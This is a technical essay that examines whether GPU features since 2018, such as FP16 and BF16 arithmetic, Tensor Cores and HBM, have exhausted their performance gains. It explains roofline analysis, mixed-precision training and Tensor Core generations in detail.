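# GPU hardware features since 2018 (FP16, Tensor Cores, HBM, TMA, FP8, FP4) and whether their gains are exhausted

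## The claim, and how a GPU runs a neural network

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does very many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images for games. The design also suits neural networks, which mostly do multiplication and addition over large tables of numbers, and GPUs now do most of the computation for training and running AI models. NVIDIA makes the great majority of datacenter GPUs and has released a faster generation every few years since the mid-2000s. People disagree about how much of that speedup came from improvements that can't be repeated.

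Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on storing models in low-precision numbers, wrote in the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (10 December 2025) that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes later gains to six one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic (FP16); Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor; the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which copies blocks of data while the processor computes; 8-bit arithmetic (FP8); and 4-bit arithmetic (FP4).

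His argument starts a long way from any price list, with the physics of moving data. To compute anything useful, a chip has to bring information from far away to the place where the arithmetic happens, and then combine it there. Smaller transistors keep making the combining cheaper. They do much less for the moving, whose cost, Dettmers says, grows with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, the small fast memory on a processor. The first, second and third levels of cache use the same technology, yet the larger ones are slower because their data sit farther from the computing core. A designer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s on one chip, he says, and it would be useless because the memory could never keep it supplied. (FLOP/s are floating-point operations per second. A TFLOP/s is a trillion of them, and 10 exaFLOP/s is ten million TFLOP/s.)

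Dettmers does not derive the square law, but its general direction is hardly controversial. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also points out that a modern memory cell takes tens of nanoseconds to operate, while a transistor takes less than one. The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has widened in real products too. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit speed grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6% across the fastest NVIDIA datacenter GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025.

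Dettmers next argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He says AI avoided this for a while because GPUs improved exponentially, so developers got linear gains for roughly linear costs. Once the gains from the six features run out, he expects costs to grow exponentially. Citing his own research into which number formats work best, he says any further change to them will only trade memory use against computing speed. He sees some gains left at the level of the rack, the cabinet in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine, but expects those to run out "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". On his account, scaling, meaning progress from ever larger models and training runs, has one or perhaps two years left.

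Dettmers gives no prices to support the 2018 date, which is odd for a claim about performance per cost. Near the end of the post, he also concedes that HBM can still get faster, and that chiplets (several small chips that work as one processor) and better packaging can still lower costs. The point about HBM fits poorly with the rest of the post, because HBM is one of the six features he lists as quickly exhausted.

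### When the six features arrived

Read literally, the claim also has a problem with dates, because FP16, HBM and Tensor Cores all appeared before 2018. *Inside Pascal* (2016) presents the P100, NVIDIA's first datacenter GPU with FP16 arithmetic in hardware and its first with HBM. NVIDIA (2017) announced the V100, which had the first Tensor Cores. NVIDIA (2022) introduced the TMA and FP8 together in the H100, and NVIDIA (2024) added FP4 with Blackwell. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the same years in their timeline.

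| Feature, in Dettmers's order | First NVIDIA datacenter generation | Year | Before 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | Pascal (P100) | 2016 | Yes |
| Tensor Cores | Volta (V100) | 2017 | Yes |
| HBM | Pascal (P100) | 2016 | Yes |
| TMA | Hopper (H100) | 2022 | No |
| FP8 arithmetic | Hopper (H100) | 2022 | No |
| FP4 arithmetic | Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | No |

So half the list (FP16, Tensor Cores and HBM) predates the supposed peak. Much of the practical benefit of these three may well have come after 2018, though, because new hardware is useful only once software uses it, and in 2017 NVIDIA was still working with the makers of deep learning software to bring Tensor Cores to ordinary researchers. The hardware also kept getting faster. A V100 reaches 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and reads its memory at 900 GB/s, while an H100 reaches 989 TFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s. That is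 about 7.9 times the arithmetic throughput and 3.7 times the bandwidth, with the same 16-bit inputs and practically the same chip area (815 and 814 square millimetres).

This reading creates a problem for Dettmers's argument, though. If a larger Tensor Core or a faster HBM stack counts as part of the feature, then designers have added the feature again in every generation, and it isn't a one-off. If it doesn't count, the nearly eightfold gain in 16-bit speed needs another explanation, and that gain is larger than the combined gain from FP8 and FP4, each of which roughly doubles peak speed. The comparison also leaves out price. Launch prices of the fastest GPUs rose by 22.7% a year over the period that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, and a chip eight times as fast at eight times the price would provide no more speed per dollar.

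### What the chip does with a model

A layer of a language model holds a table of learned numbers, called weights, with D rows and F columns. The model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of D numbers, and the layer turns that list into a new list of F numbers. To get each new number, the GPU multiplies the D inputs by the D weights in one column and adds up the products. Doing this for a batch of B tokens is a matrix multiplication, which takes B × D × F multiplications and almost as many additions. By convention, a multiply-add counts as two operations, so the total is 2BDF. The model has other steps, but matrix multiplication matters most for speed, both in training and in use.

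No output depends on another, which is why a parallel chip helps so much. A GPU consists largely of nearly identical units called streaming multiprocessors, each with many small cores that can do one multiply-add per clock tick. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so peak speed is twice the number of cores times the clock rate. The P100 had 3,584 cores running at 1.48 GHz, and 3,584 × 2 operations × 1.48 billion ticks per second gives 10.6 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, the figure NVIDIA published. The chip reaches that speed only if every core has numbers to work on at every tick.

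The GPU stores those numbers at several distances from the cores. Registers inside each multiprocessor hold the values in use. The rest of the on-chip memory is the next closest, and on an H100 it consists of 256 KB in each of 132 multiprocessors and a 50 MB cache that they all share, or about 83 MB in total. The 80 GB of HBM is off the chip, and it holds about a thousand times as much but is much slower to reach. Language models are too large for the on-chip memory. Llama 2-13B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 13 billion weights, which take up 26 GB at two bytes each. Nearly all of that has to move from HBM to the chip every time the model runs.

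### The roofline

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace depends on how much work the chip gets out of each byte it fetches. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity: the operations a task performs, divided by the bytes it moves. The roofline model turns the ratio into a ceiling on speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains it for AI chips (the book is an online text that Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025), and the rule fits on one line:

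attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph with intensity on the horizontal axis, the ceiling rises at a slope set by memory bandwidth, then flattens at the chip's peak. The formula assumes that the chip fetches data and computes at the same time. If it can't, the two times add up, and the job may take up to twice as long.

NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOP/s of 16-bit Tensor Core arithmetic for the H100, marked with an asterisk because the figure applies only to sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary, dense matrices run at half that speed, 989 TFLOP/s. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s, so it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Memory limits tasks that do fewer operations per byte ("memory-bound"), and arithmetic limits tasks that do more ("compute-bound").

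For a matrix multiplication in 16-bit numbers, the GPU reads 2BD + 2DF bytes and writes 2BF, so the intensity is BDF / (BD + DF + BF), which is close to B when B is much smaller than D and F. The intensity of a layer is therefore roughly the number of tokens processed each time the weights are read. With one token, the H100 can reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of its peak. With 100 tokens, it can reach about 335 TFLOP/s. It needs about 295 tokens to reach its peak by this approximation, or 318 by the exact formula for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix.

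The same division shows what Dettmers means by useless arithmetic. With the H100's memory bandwidth, his 10-exaFLOP/s chip would need about three million operations per byte to stay busy. Real chips have moved in that direction, though far less. The threshold for 16-bit work rose from about 29 operations per byte on the P100 to 139 on the V100.

The six features affect different parts of the roof. Tensor Cores raise the flat part, and HBM makes the slope steeper. Halving the bits per number helps with both, because the chip does about twice as many operations per second and each number takes half the bytes. The batch size needed to reach the peak therefore hardly changes. For Google's TPU v5e chip, How To Scale Your Model gives 240 tokens in 16 bits and 243 in 8 bits. The TMA helps a program fetch data and compute at the same time, which brings it closer to the roof without changing the roof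 itself.

### Training, prefill and decode

In training, a developer runs huge batches of text through a model and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Each time a chip reads the weights, it uses them for thousands of tokens, so the big matrix multiplications are well past the threshold and arithmetic limits the speed within each chip. The bottleneck varies more in inference, the use of a finished model.

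Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. The GPU can handle the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as in training, because they are all available from the start. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid recomputing the entire text at every step, the software stores some intermediate results for each earlier token, called "keys" and "values", in the KV cache. The GPU rereads this cache for every new token.

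Llama 2-13B on one H100 shows how different the two phases are. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the model's KV cache at 6.7 GB for 8,192 tokens. To write the next token for one user, the GPU must read 26 GB of weights and 6.7 GB of cache, which takes 9.8 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The arithmetic takes about 0.03 milliseconds. So the user gets at most about 100 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. By contrast, prefill of an 8,192-token prompt needs at least 0.2 seconds of arithmetic, while the GPU can read the weights in 8 milliseconds.

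Serving many users together lets the GPU read the weights once for all of them. But it takes about 295 simultaneous users to keep the H100's arithmetic units busy, and with texts of this length their caches would fill 2 TB, while the chip has 80 GB. Each user also has a separate cache, so serving users together doesn't reduce the cache reads. In its original design, attention, the step that compares the new token with all the earlier ones, performs only about one operation per byte of cache, however many users there are. Newer models shrink the cache by letting several parts of the attention step share the same keys and values (four parts per set in Llama 3 8B), which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For long texts, decode therefore speeds up a great deal with faster memory but hardly at all with faster Tensor Cores.

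### Three questions in one claim

Dettmers treats three questions as one, but answering one does not settle the others. A reader can therefore accept his premise about data movement without accepting his conclusion about AI.

Whether designers can repeat an improvement depends on the feature. Number formats can shrink only until models can't tolerate fewer bits. Improving Tensor Cores or HBM again means making them larger or faster, which NVIDIA has done repeatedly so far.

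Chips could keep improving even if all six features were exhausted, because designers might still gain from denser transistors or larger packages. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which none of the six features speeds up, went from 15.7 TFLOP/s on the V100 to 67 on the H100. Such gains count against a claim about cost only if they exceed the rise in price. Conversely, every feature could have years of growth left while buyers got no more speed for their money, because sellers charged more.

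AI progress may not depend on better chips, because developers can also buy more chips, find better training methods, or make better use of the chips they own. Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week that the industry was vastly underusing its current chips, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). Dettmers partly agrees, citing two Chinese companies, MoonshotAI and Z.ai, as evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without enormous resources. He also warns that better research could turn their rivals' large hardware investments into a liability. If he is right, a stall in GPUs would not be enough to stop AI progress. His forecast covers only one or two years, so it can be checked. The first year is nearly over, and models have kept improving.

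## Sixteen-bit arithmetic (FP16)

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation called floating point. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the power of two, and the rest hold the fraction (or mantissa), which sets the digits. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a fixed offset that allows negative powers. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and 1.625 in binary is 1.101. The first digit is always 1, so the format doesn't store it.

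For years, the standard format for training neural networks was FP32, which has 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both have 16, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent. BF16 is short for "brain floating point", after the Google Brain research group.

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1, 8, 23 | 1, 5, 10 | 1, 8, 7 |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
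| Smallest value at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0000001 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| Gap between neighbours near 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.5 | 4 |

A format's exponent bits determine its range, and its fraction bits determine the spacing between its numbers. BF16 covers practically the same range as FP32, but its numbers are eight times as far apart as FP16's. FP16 also has less precise "subnormal" numbers from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ up to 6.1 × 10⁻⁵.

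### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A 16-bit number takes two bytes instead of the four in FP32, so the same memory holds twice as many numbers and delivers twice as many per second. The weights of Llama 2-13B would take 52 GB in FP32 instead of 26 GB, and an H100 would need twice as long to read them for each new token.

The savings in arithmetic come mostly from the multiplier. To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit combines the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions. Multiplying the fractions takes the most energy and time, according to *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (2023). As in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Counting the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, FP16 needs 121 and BF16 needs 64.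 WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, gives the same figures. The rule roughly matches *BFloat16*, in which Google engineers Wang and Kanwar (2019) put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one.

A complete arithmetic unit shrinks much less, because it must also add each product to a running total, usually in 32 bits. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1.5-fold saving in area and a threefold gain in power efficiency for BF16 units over 32-bit ones. *FPnew* (2020) measured a finished chip and found that an FP16 multiply-add took about half the energy of an FP32 one, and that a format with BF16's layout took another 12% less. *TransDot* (2026) reports a similar ratio for a newer design, with 3.75 picojoules per operation in FP32 and 1.85 in FP16 when the unit processes two numbers at once.

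The P100 got its FP16 speed in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *Mixed-Precision Programming with CUDA 8*, each core could process two FP16 numbers packed into the space of one 32-bit number, which raised the chip's peak from 10.6 to 21.2 TFLOP/s. A program that handled FP16 numbers one at a time got no speedup. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs had used FP16 mostly to store data such as image textures, which saved memory but didn't speed up the arithmetic.

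### Mixed-precision training

Simply switching a training run from FP32 to FP16 often ruins the model. Researchers at Baidu and NVIDIA published the standard remedy in October 2017. In the method of Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, each training step goes as follows:

1. Keep a "master copy" of the weights in FP32, and round it to FP16 for use in this step.
2. Run the training examples through the model. Multiply in FP16, but add up the products in FP32.
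3. Compute the loss, a number that measures the model's error, and multiply it by a large constant.
4. Work backwards through the model in FP16 to get the gradients, which show how the loss changes with each weight.
5. Divide the gradients by the same constant, and use them to update the FP32 master copy.

The master copy matters because a single update is often tiny compared with the weight it changes. If a weight is 1 and an update is 0.0003, the result rounds back to 1 in FP16, because the next FP16 number above 1 is 1.00098. A thousand such updates should bring the weight to 1.3, but it stays at 1 in FP16, while FP32 is precise enough to record each update. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser without the master copy, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. With the copy, it matched FP32. Storing both versions takes 50% more memory for weights than plain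 FP32 training. But most of the memory in their runs went to activations, the intermediate results saved for the backward pass, so total memory use still fell by roughly half.

Long sums have the same problem. Between 2,048 and 4,096, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so a program that keeps adding 1 to an FP16 total gets stuck at 2,048. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for every output, and for some of the models that Narang and colleagues tested, FP16 totals weren't accurate enough.

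Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant to keep small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero and contributes nothing to the weight's update. Multiplying the loss by 65,536 multiplies every gradient by the same factor, by the chain rule. The 10⁻⁸ gradient becomes 6.55 × 10⁻⁴, which FP16 can store with an error of about 0.03%. Converting the stored value to FP32 and dividing by 65,536 gives 0.9997 × 10⁻⁸.

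The constant can't be too large, though. With a scale of 65,536, a gradient of 1 exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504 and becomes infinite. Modern software therefore adjusts the scale during training. It raises the scale after a run of steps without an overflow, and lowers it and skips the update when an overflow occurs. Even with a large scale, some gradients may still round to zero. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all the gradients in a network's first layer did so without scaling, and over a third still did at a scale of 65,536.

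Narang and colleagues tested the method on most of the main uses of neural networks at the time. Six image classifiers came within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy without loss scaling (ResNet-50 scored 76.04% against 75.92%). The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without scaling, but with a factor of only 8 it scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in FP32. A language model that was large for its time diverged after 300,000 steps without scaling, but scaling its loss by 128 fixed this. The speech recognisers made 5 to 10% fewer errors than in FP32, perhaps because the rounding discouraged overfitting, though the researchers ran those tests on older GPUs that used FP16 only to store numbers. On a V100, individual operations limited by memory or arithmetic ran two to six times as fast as in FP32. The researchers left the speed of complete training runs to later work.

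### Why BF16 took over

Loss scaling works, but it complicates large training runs because all the chips have to check for overflows and agree on the scale before each update (Qi, Liu et al., 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). BF16 avoids this because a gradient that fits in FP32's range nearly always fits in BF16's.

Google used BF16 in its own chips first. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook then tested it on image, speech, translation and recommendation models in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019). They simulated the format on FP32 hardware and matched FP32 results almost exactly, with no loss scaling and no changes to the training settings. NVIDIA added BF16 to the A100 in 2020, with the same Tensor Core speed as FP16, which left little reason to use FP16 with loss scaling. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), BF16 became the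 most common format for training language models, including Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral.

BF16 is less precise than FP16. A BF16 weight of 1 changes only if the update is at least about 0.004, eight times the minimum in FP16. Zamirai and colleagues trained a language model entirely in BF16, without an FP32 master copy of the weights. It ended up 7% less accurate on new data than its FP32 counterpart because rounding erased small updates. One remedy is stochastic rounding, which preserves small updates on average by rounding up or down at random, with odds that depend on how close each neighbouring value is. It fully closed the gap with FP32 in five of seven applications. Most developers kept the FP32 master copy instead, and BF16's lower precision then seemed to do little harm in ordinary training.

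### The return to FP16 in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve a model's reasoning after its main training, is more sensitive to rounding. The model writes answers to problems, a checker scores them, and the training software makes successful answers more likely. Usually one program generates the answers and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights but add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. These differences build up over thousands of tokens.

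Qi and colleagues blamed BF16 for the mismatch, and found that switching to FP16 made it about 24 times smaller. For their main test, they chose 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts, so a sound training method should reach nearly 100%. In BF16, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best BF16 correction was stable but stopped at 95%, while FP16 reached 99%. Generating answers in FP32 also stabilised BF16 training, but was nearly three times slower.

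Other groups have confirmed that FP16 reduces the mismatch, but they have not always found a benefit. *Relax* (2026) measured a 7.7-fold reduction on a model with four billion weights. FP16 sped up learning early on, but the final scores were about equal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Precision* that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their runs. They argue that the mismatch gets worse as training becomes unstable, and they suppressed the mismatch by making the updates smaller.

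*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (an NVIDIA study by Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement. In their experiments, BF16 training collapsed only when certain compiler optimisations were on in the program that generates answers. Turning them off prevented the collapse and made each step less than 2% slower. FP16 still learned in fewer steps even when they made the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

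Nazemi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weight rounding. The FP32 master copy records every update, but the model runs on a 16-bit copy, which changes only once enough updates have accumulated. Updates in reinforcement learning are around 10⁻⁶, while a typical weight in their model had to move by 6 × 10⁻⁵ to change in BF16. After the first four updates, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16. With stochastic rounding, the model learned as fast in BF16 as in FP16. These results also suggest a drawback to the smaller updates that Zhang and colleagues recommend, which would leave even more weights unchanged in BF16.

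FP16 may not be practical for the largest models. Nazemi and colleagues had frequent overflows on a model with 397 billion weights, even with a loss scale of only 1,024, and every overflow wasted the answers generated for that update. BF16 with better rounding looks like the safer choice at that size. In either case, the improvement comes from software and doesn't make the hardware run faster.

### How much of the speedup came from the format

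Comparisons between FP32 and FP16 often include the effect of Tensor Cores, which arrived a year after FP16 arithmetic. Figures from NVIDIA (2020) for the V100 and A100, together with those for the P100, separate the effect of FP16 arithmetic from that of Tensor Cores. All figures are peak dense throughput in TFLOP/s.

| GPU | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, ordinary cores | FP16, Tensor Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
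| P100 (2016) | 10.6 | 21.2 | none |
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 31.4 | 125 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 78 | 312 |

On the V100, switching from FP32 to FP16 doubled the speed and Tensor Cores multiplied it by another four, for a total speedup of eight times. On the A100, FP16 is four times as fast as FP32 on the ordinary cores but exactly twice as fast on the Tensor Cores, which process FP32 data at 156 TFLOP/s. The Tensor Cores internally shorten the FP32 fraction to 10 bits, the same length as in FP16, so this factor of two probably comes from moving half as many bits through the chip.

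FP16 alone roughly doubles the speed of a task, whether arithmetic or memory limits it. This fits the speedups Narang and colleagues measured on the V100, which were about two times for operations limited by memory and up to six times for those that could use Tensor Cores.

### What is left

Dettmers is right that this gain can't be repeated, because developers have already moved nearly all the heavy arithmetic in AI from 32 bits to 16 or fewer. But some of the practical benefit came after the 2018 peak he describes, because BF16 made 16-bit training much easier and NVIDIA's GPUs didn't support it until 2020.

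Sixteen-bit arithmetic is now the fallback for the parts of a model that can't tolerate lower precision. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, but kept 16% of its linear layers (which do the big matrix multiplications) in BF16. They also kept the attention calculations in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights in FP32. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) likewise leaves the last 15% of the network in high precision. This caution seems justified, because one recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) that used 4 bits in every layer failed after 300 billion tokens. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), the developers used 4-bit arithmetic throughout the layers for about 4.5 trillion tokens, then switched to BF16 for the rest of a 6-trillion-token schedule.

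These exceptions keep 16-bit speed important. Suppose 16% of a model's matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 while the rest runs four times as fast. The total time falls to 37% of the original, a speedup of 2.7 times instead of 4, and the BF16 layers take 43% of the new total.

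## Tensor Cores

On the V100, Tensor Cores performed FP16 matrix arithmetic four times as fast as the ordinary cores, because each instruction did more work.

A GPU issues instructions to groups of 32 threads, called warps, and each thread has its own lane of arithmetic hardware. An ordinary multiply-add instruction does one multiply-add per lane, or two if the program packs its FP16 numbers in pairs. Before doing the arithmetic, the chip has to fetch the instruction, decode it and read its inputs from registers. It repeats these steps for every multiply-add instruction, even though a large matrix multiplication consists of billions of multiply-adds in a fixed order.

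*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts the energy overhead of preparing each instruction at 30 picojoules. An FP16 multiply-add itself takes only 1.5 picojoules, so preparation uses about 95% of the energy. More complex instructions do more arithmetic with the same overhead.

| Instruction | Arithmetic energy | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total |
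|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add (HFMA) | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four products added together (HDP4A) | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiply-add (HMMA) | 110 pJ | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiply-add (IMMA) | 160 pJ | 19% | 16% |

Dally estimates that the FP16 matrix instruction, which does 64 multiply-adds, cuts the total energy of each one from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules, a 14-fold saving. The estimates assume an old 45-nanometre process, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values. Dally credits complex instructions with a gain of about 12.5 times in single-chip inference speed between 2012 and 2023. His slide lists energy overheads of 2,000% and 500% for the simple instructions and 22% and 16% for the matrix ones, but the matrix figures only make sense as shares of total energy. Lecture slides from Stanford CS348K (2024), a course on visual computing,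 give 27% for the FP16 matrix instruction, citing a talk Dally gave in 2018.

A first-generation Tensor Core computes D = A × B + C, where A and B are 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers, and C and D hold FP16 or FP32 numbers. Each number in D is the sum of four products and one number from C:

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ + c

D has 16 of these numbers, so the unit does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per clock tick. The V100 has 640 Tensor Cores running at about 1.53 GHz, and 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion gives the published 125 TFLOP/s. The P100, which had no Tensor Cores, reached about 21 TFLOP/s.

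For larger matrices, software splits the inputs into tiles and uses C to carry the running total from one step to the next. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2,048³ (about 8.6 billion) 4 × 4 steps, which would keep all 640 Tensor Cores busy for 8.8 milliseconds.

According to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), a technical history from SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA added Tensor Cores to the V100 only a few months before the design went to the factory. Google had been using a matrix unit in its own AI chip, the TPU, since 2015. The first TPU had a 256 × 256 grid of 8-bit multiply-add circuits. Each circuit kept one weight and passed the inputs to its neighbour, so the chip could read an input once and use it 256 times. Later TPUs have similar grids that multiply BF16 numbers. AMD introduced its equivalent, the Matrix Core, in the MI100 GPU in 2020.

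### From Volta to Rubin

NVIDIA has since made the instruction multiply much larger matrices and changed where the matrices are stored while the Tensor Core works on them. In the table, a tile of M × N × K means that one instruction multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, with 16-bit inputs.

| Generation | Tile, M × N × K | Threads that issue it | Location of inputs | Location of results | Main formats added |
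|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | 8 × 8 × 4 | 8 | Registers | Registers | FP16 |
| Ampere (2020) | 16 × 8 × 16 | 32 | Registers | Registers | BF16, TF32, FP64 |
| Hopper (2022) | Up to 64 × 256 × 16 | 128 | Shared memory (A may be in registers) | Registers | FP8 |
| Blackwell (2024) | Up to 256 × 256 × 16 | 1 | Shared memory (A may be in tensor memory) | Tensor memory | FP6, FP4 |

One Tensor Core instruction did 256 multiply-adds on Volta and does about a million on Blackwell. According to Patel and Chen, instructions grew after Volta mainly to reduce data movement per calculation. Doubling all three dimensions of a tile requires eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much data, so the chip uses each number twice as many times after fetching it.

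Until Hopper, the threads taking part in a matrix multiplication held the matrices in their registers, so larger tiles needed more threads and crowded the registers. Hopper's Tensor Cores can read their inputs directly from shared memory, an on-chip memory that programs manage themselves. Blackwell moved the results out of the registers too, into a new 256 KB "tensor memory" in each multiprocessor, which is as large as all of the multiprocessor's registers together. The results benefit most from being stored close to the arithmetic because the Tensor Core reads and writes these running totals at every step, while it needs each input tile only once. Threads no longer have to hold any part of the matrices, and a single thread can start the whole operation.

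These changes created a lot of work for programmers. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out that Hopper's fastest matrix programs don't run on Blackwell at all, so engineers had to rewrite them. Rubin, the 2026 generation, can run Blackwell's programs, but they need further tuning to reach Rubin's full speed.

The usefulness of new number formats has also depended on software. NVIDIA added 4-bit integers with Turing in 2018. Good methods for running language models in that format took another four years, and by then NVIDIA had dropped it from Hopper's new matrix instruction. NVIDIA has also cut back on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers don't, to make room for low-precision circuits.

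The next table splits each chip's dense FP16 peak into its factors, with the clock rates that the published peaks imply.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Cores | 640 | 432 | 528 | 592 | 896 |
| FP16 multiply-adds per core per tick | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.86 | 2.18 |
| Dense FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | about 2,250 | 4,000 |

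The 1,024 for Rubin is an inference. NVIDIA writes that it doubled throughput per clock cycle by doubling K, but Ibarra and colleagues mention the doubling only for FP8 and FP4. If the doubling applied to FP16 too, the 4,000 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists would imply a clock rate of only 1.09 GHz, far below that of any earlier chip in the table.

### Skipping half the multiplications

With Ampere, NVIDIA also introduced 2:4 structured sparsity, the source of the doubled peak figures in its advertising. A developer prunes the model so that at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The GPU stores only the other two, each with a 2-bit label marking its position, so four 16-bit weights take up 36 bits instead of 64. During multiplication, the Tensor Core uses the labels to select the two matching inputs and skips the other two, which halves the arithmetic.

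Patel and Chen cite microbenchmarks, small programs that time one hardware operation in isolation, in which sparse instructions ran twice as fast as dense ones on both Ampere and Hopper, as advertised. Complete matrix multiplications on Hopper fell far short of that speedup, which they blame on poorly optimised software and the chip's power limit. Pruning also tends to make models less accurate.

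Few developers of language models seem to use 2:4 sparsity. Patel and Chen wrote in 2025 that most AI labs ignored it when serving models, apart from Chinese labs and some experiments, including at Meta. A year later, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that "nobody used it", because it meant pruning and retraining the model. Both articles come from SemiAnalysis and neither gives usage data, so these claims are informed opinion. NVIDIA's own designs also suggest that sparsity is little used. For Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 update of Blackwell, NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 peak from 10 to 15 PFLOP/s but left the sparse peak at 20, so sparsity now adds a third to the chip's peak FP4 speed instead of doubling it.

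"We're not done with sparsity," Dally said in the 2023 talk, according to NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons*. He proposed applying it to activations (intermediate results) as well as weights, and Rubin does this. The feature's suggested use is in attention, where the model scores earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and uses these to combine the tokens' stored values. Rubin computes all the scores but keeps only two of every four for the remaining steps. Developers don't need to retrain the model.

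Even at the full doubling, this would remove only about a quarter of attention's matrix arithmetic, because the scoring step is as large as the combining step and remains dense. NVIDIA calls the method safe, but Ibarra and colleagues note that NVIDIA has published no accuracy data and that the cloud company CoreWeave's first Rubin results don't appear to use it. NVIDIA's headline FP4 figure for Rubin is 50 PFLOP/s with sparsity, compared with 35 PFLOP/s for dense arithmetic.

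### Measured speed and rounding

*Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) timed each type of matrix instruction on the B200 separately. With large tiles and hundreds of instructions in progress, the Tensor Cores came close to their theoretical peak in every format. Real programs usually have only one to four matrix instructions in progress, and with four, the B200 reached at most 78 to 80% of its peak.

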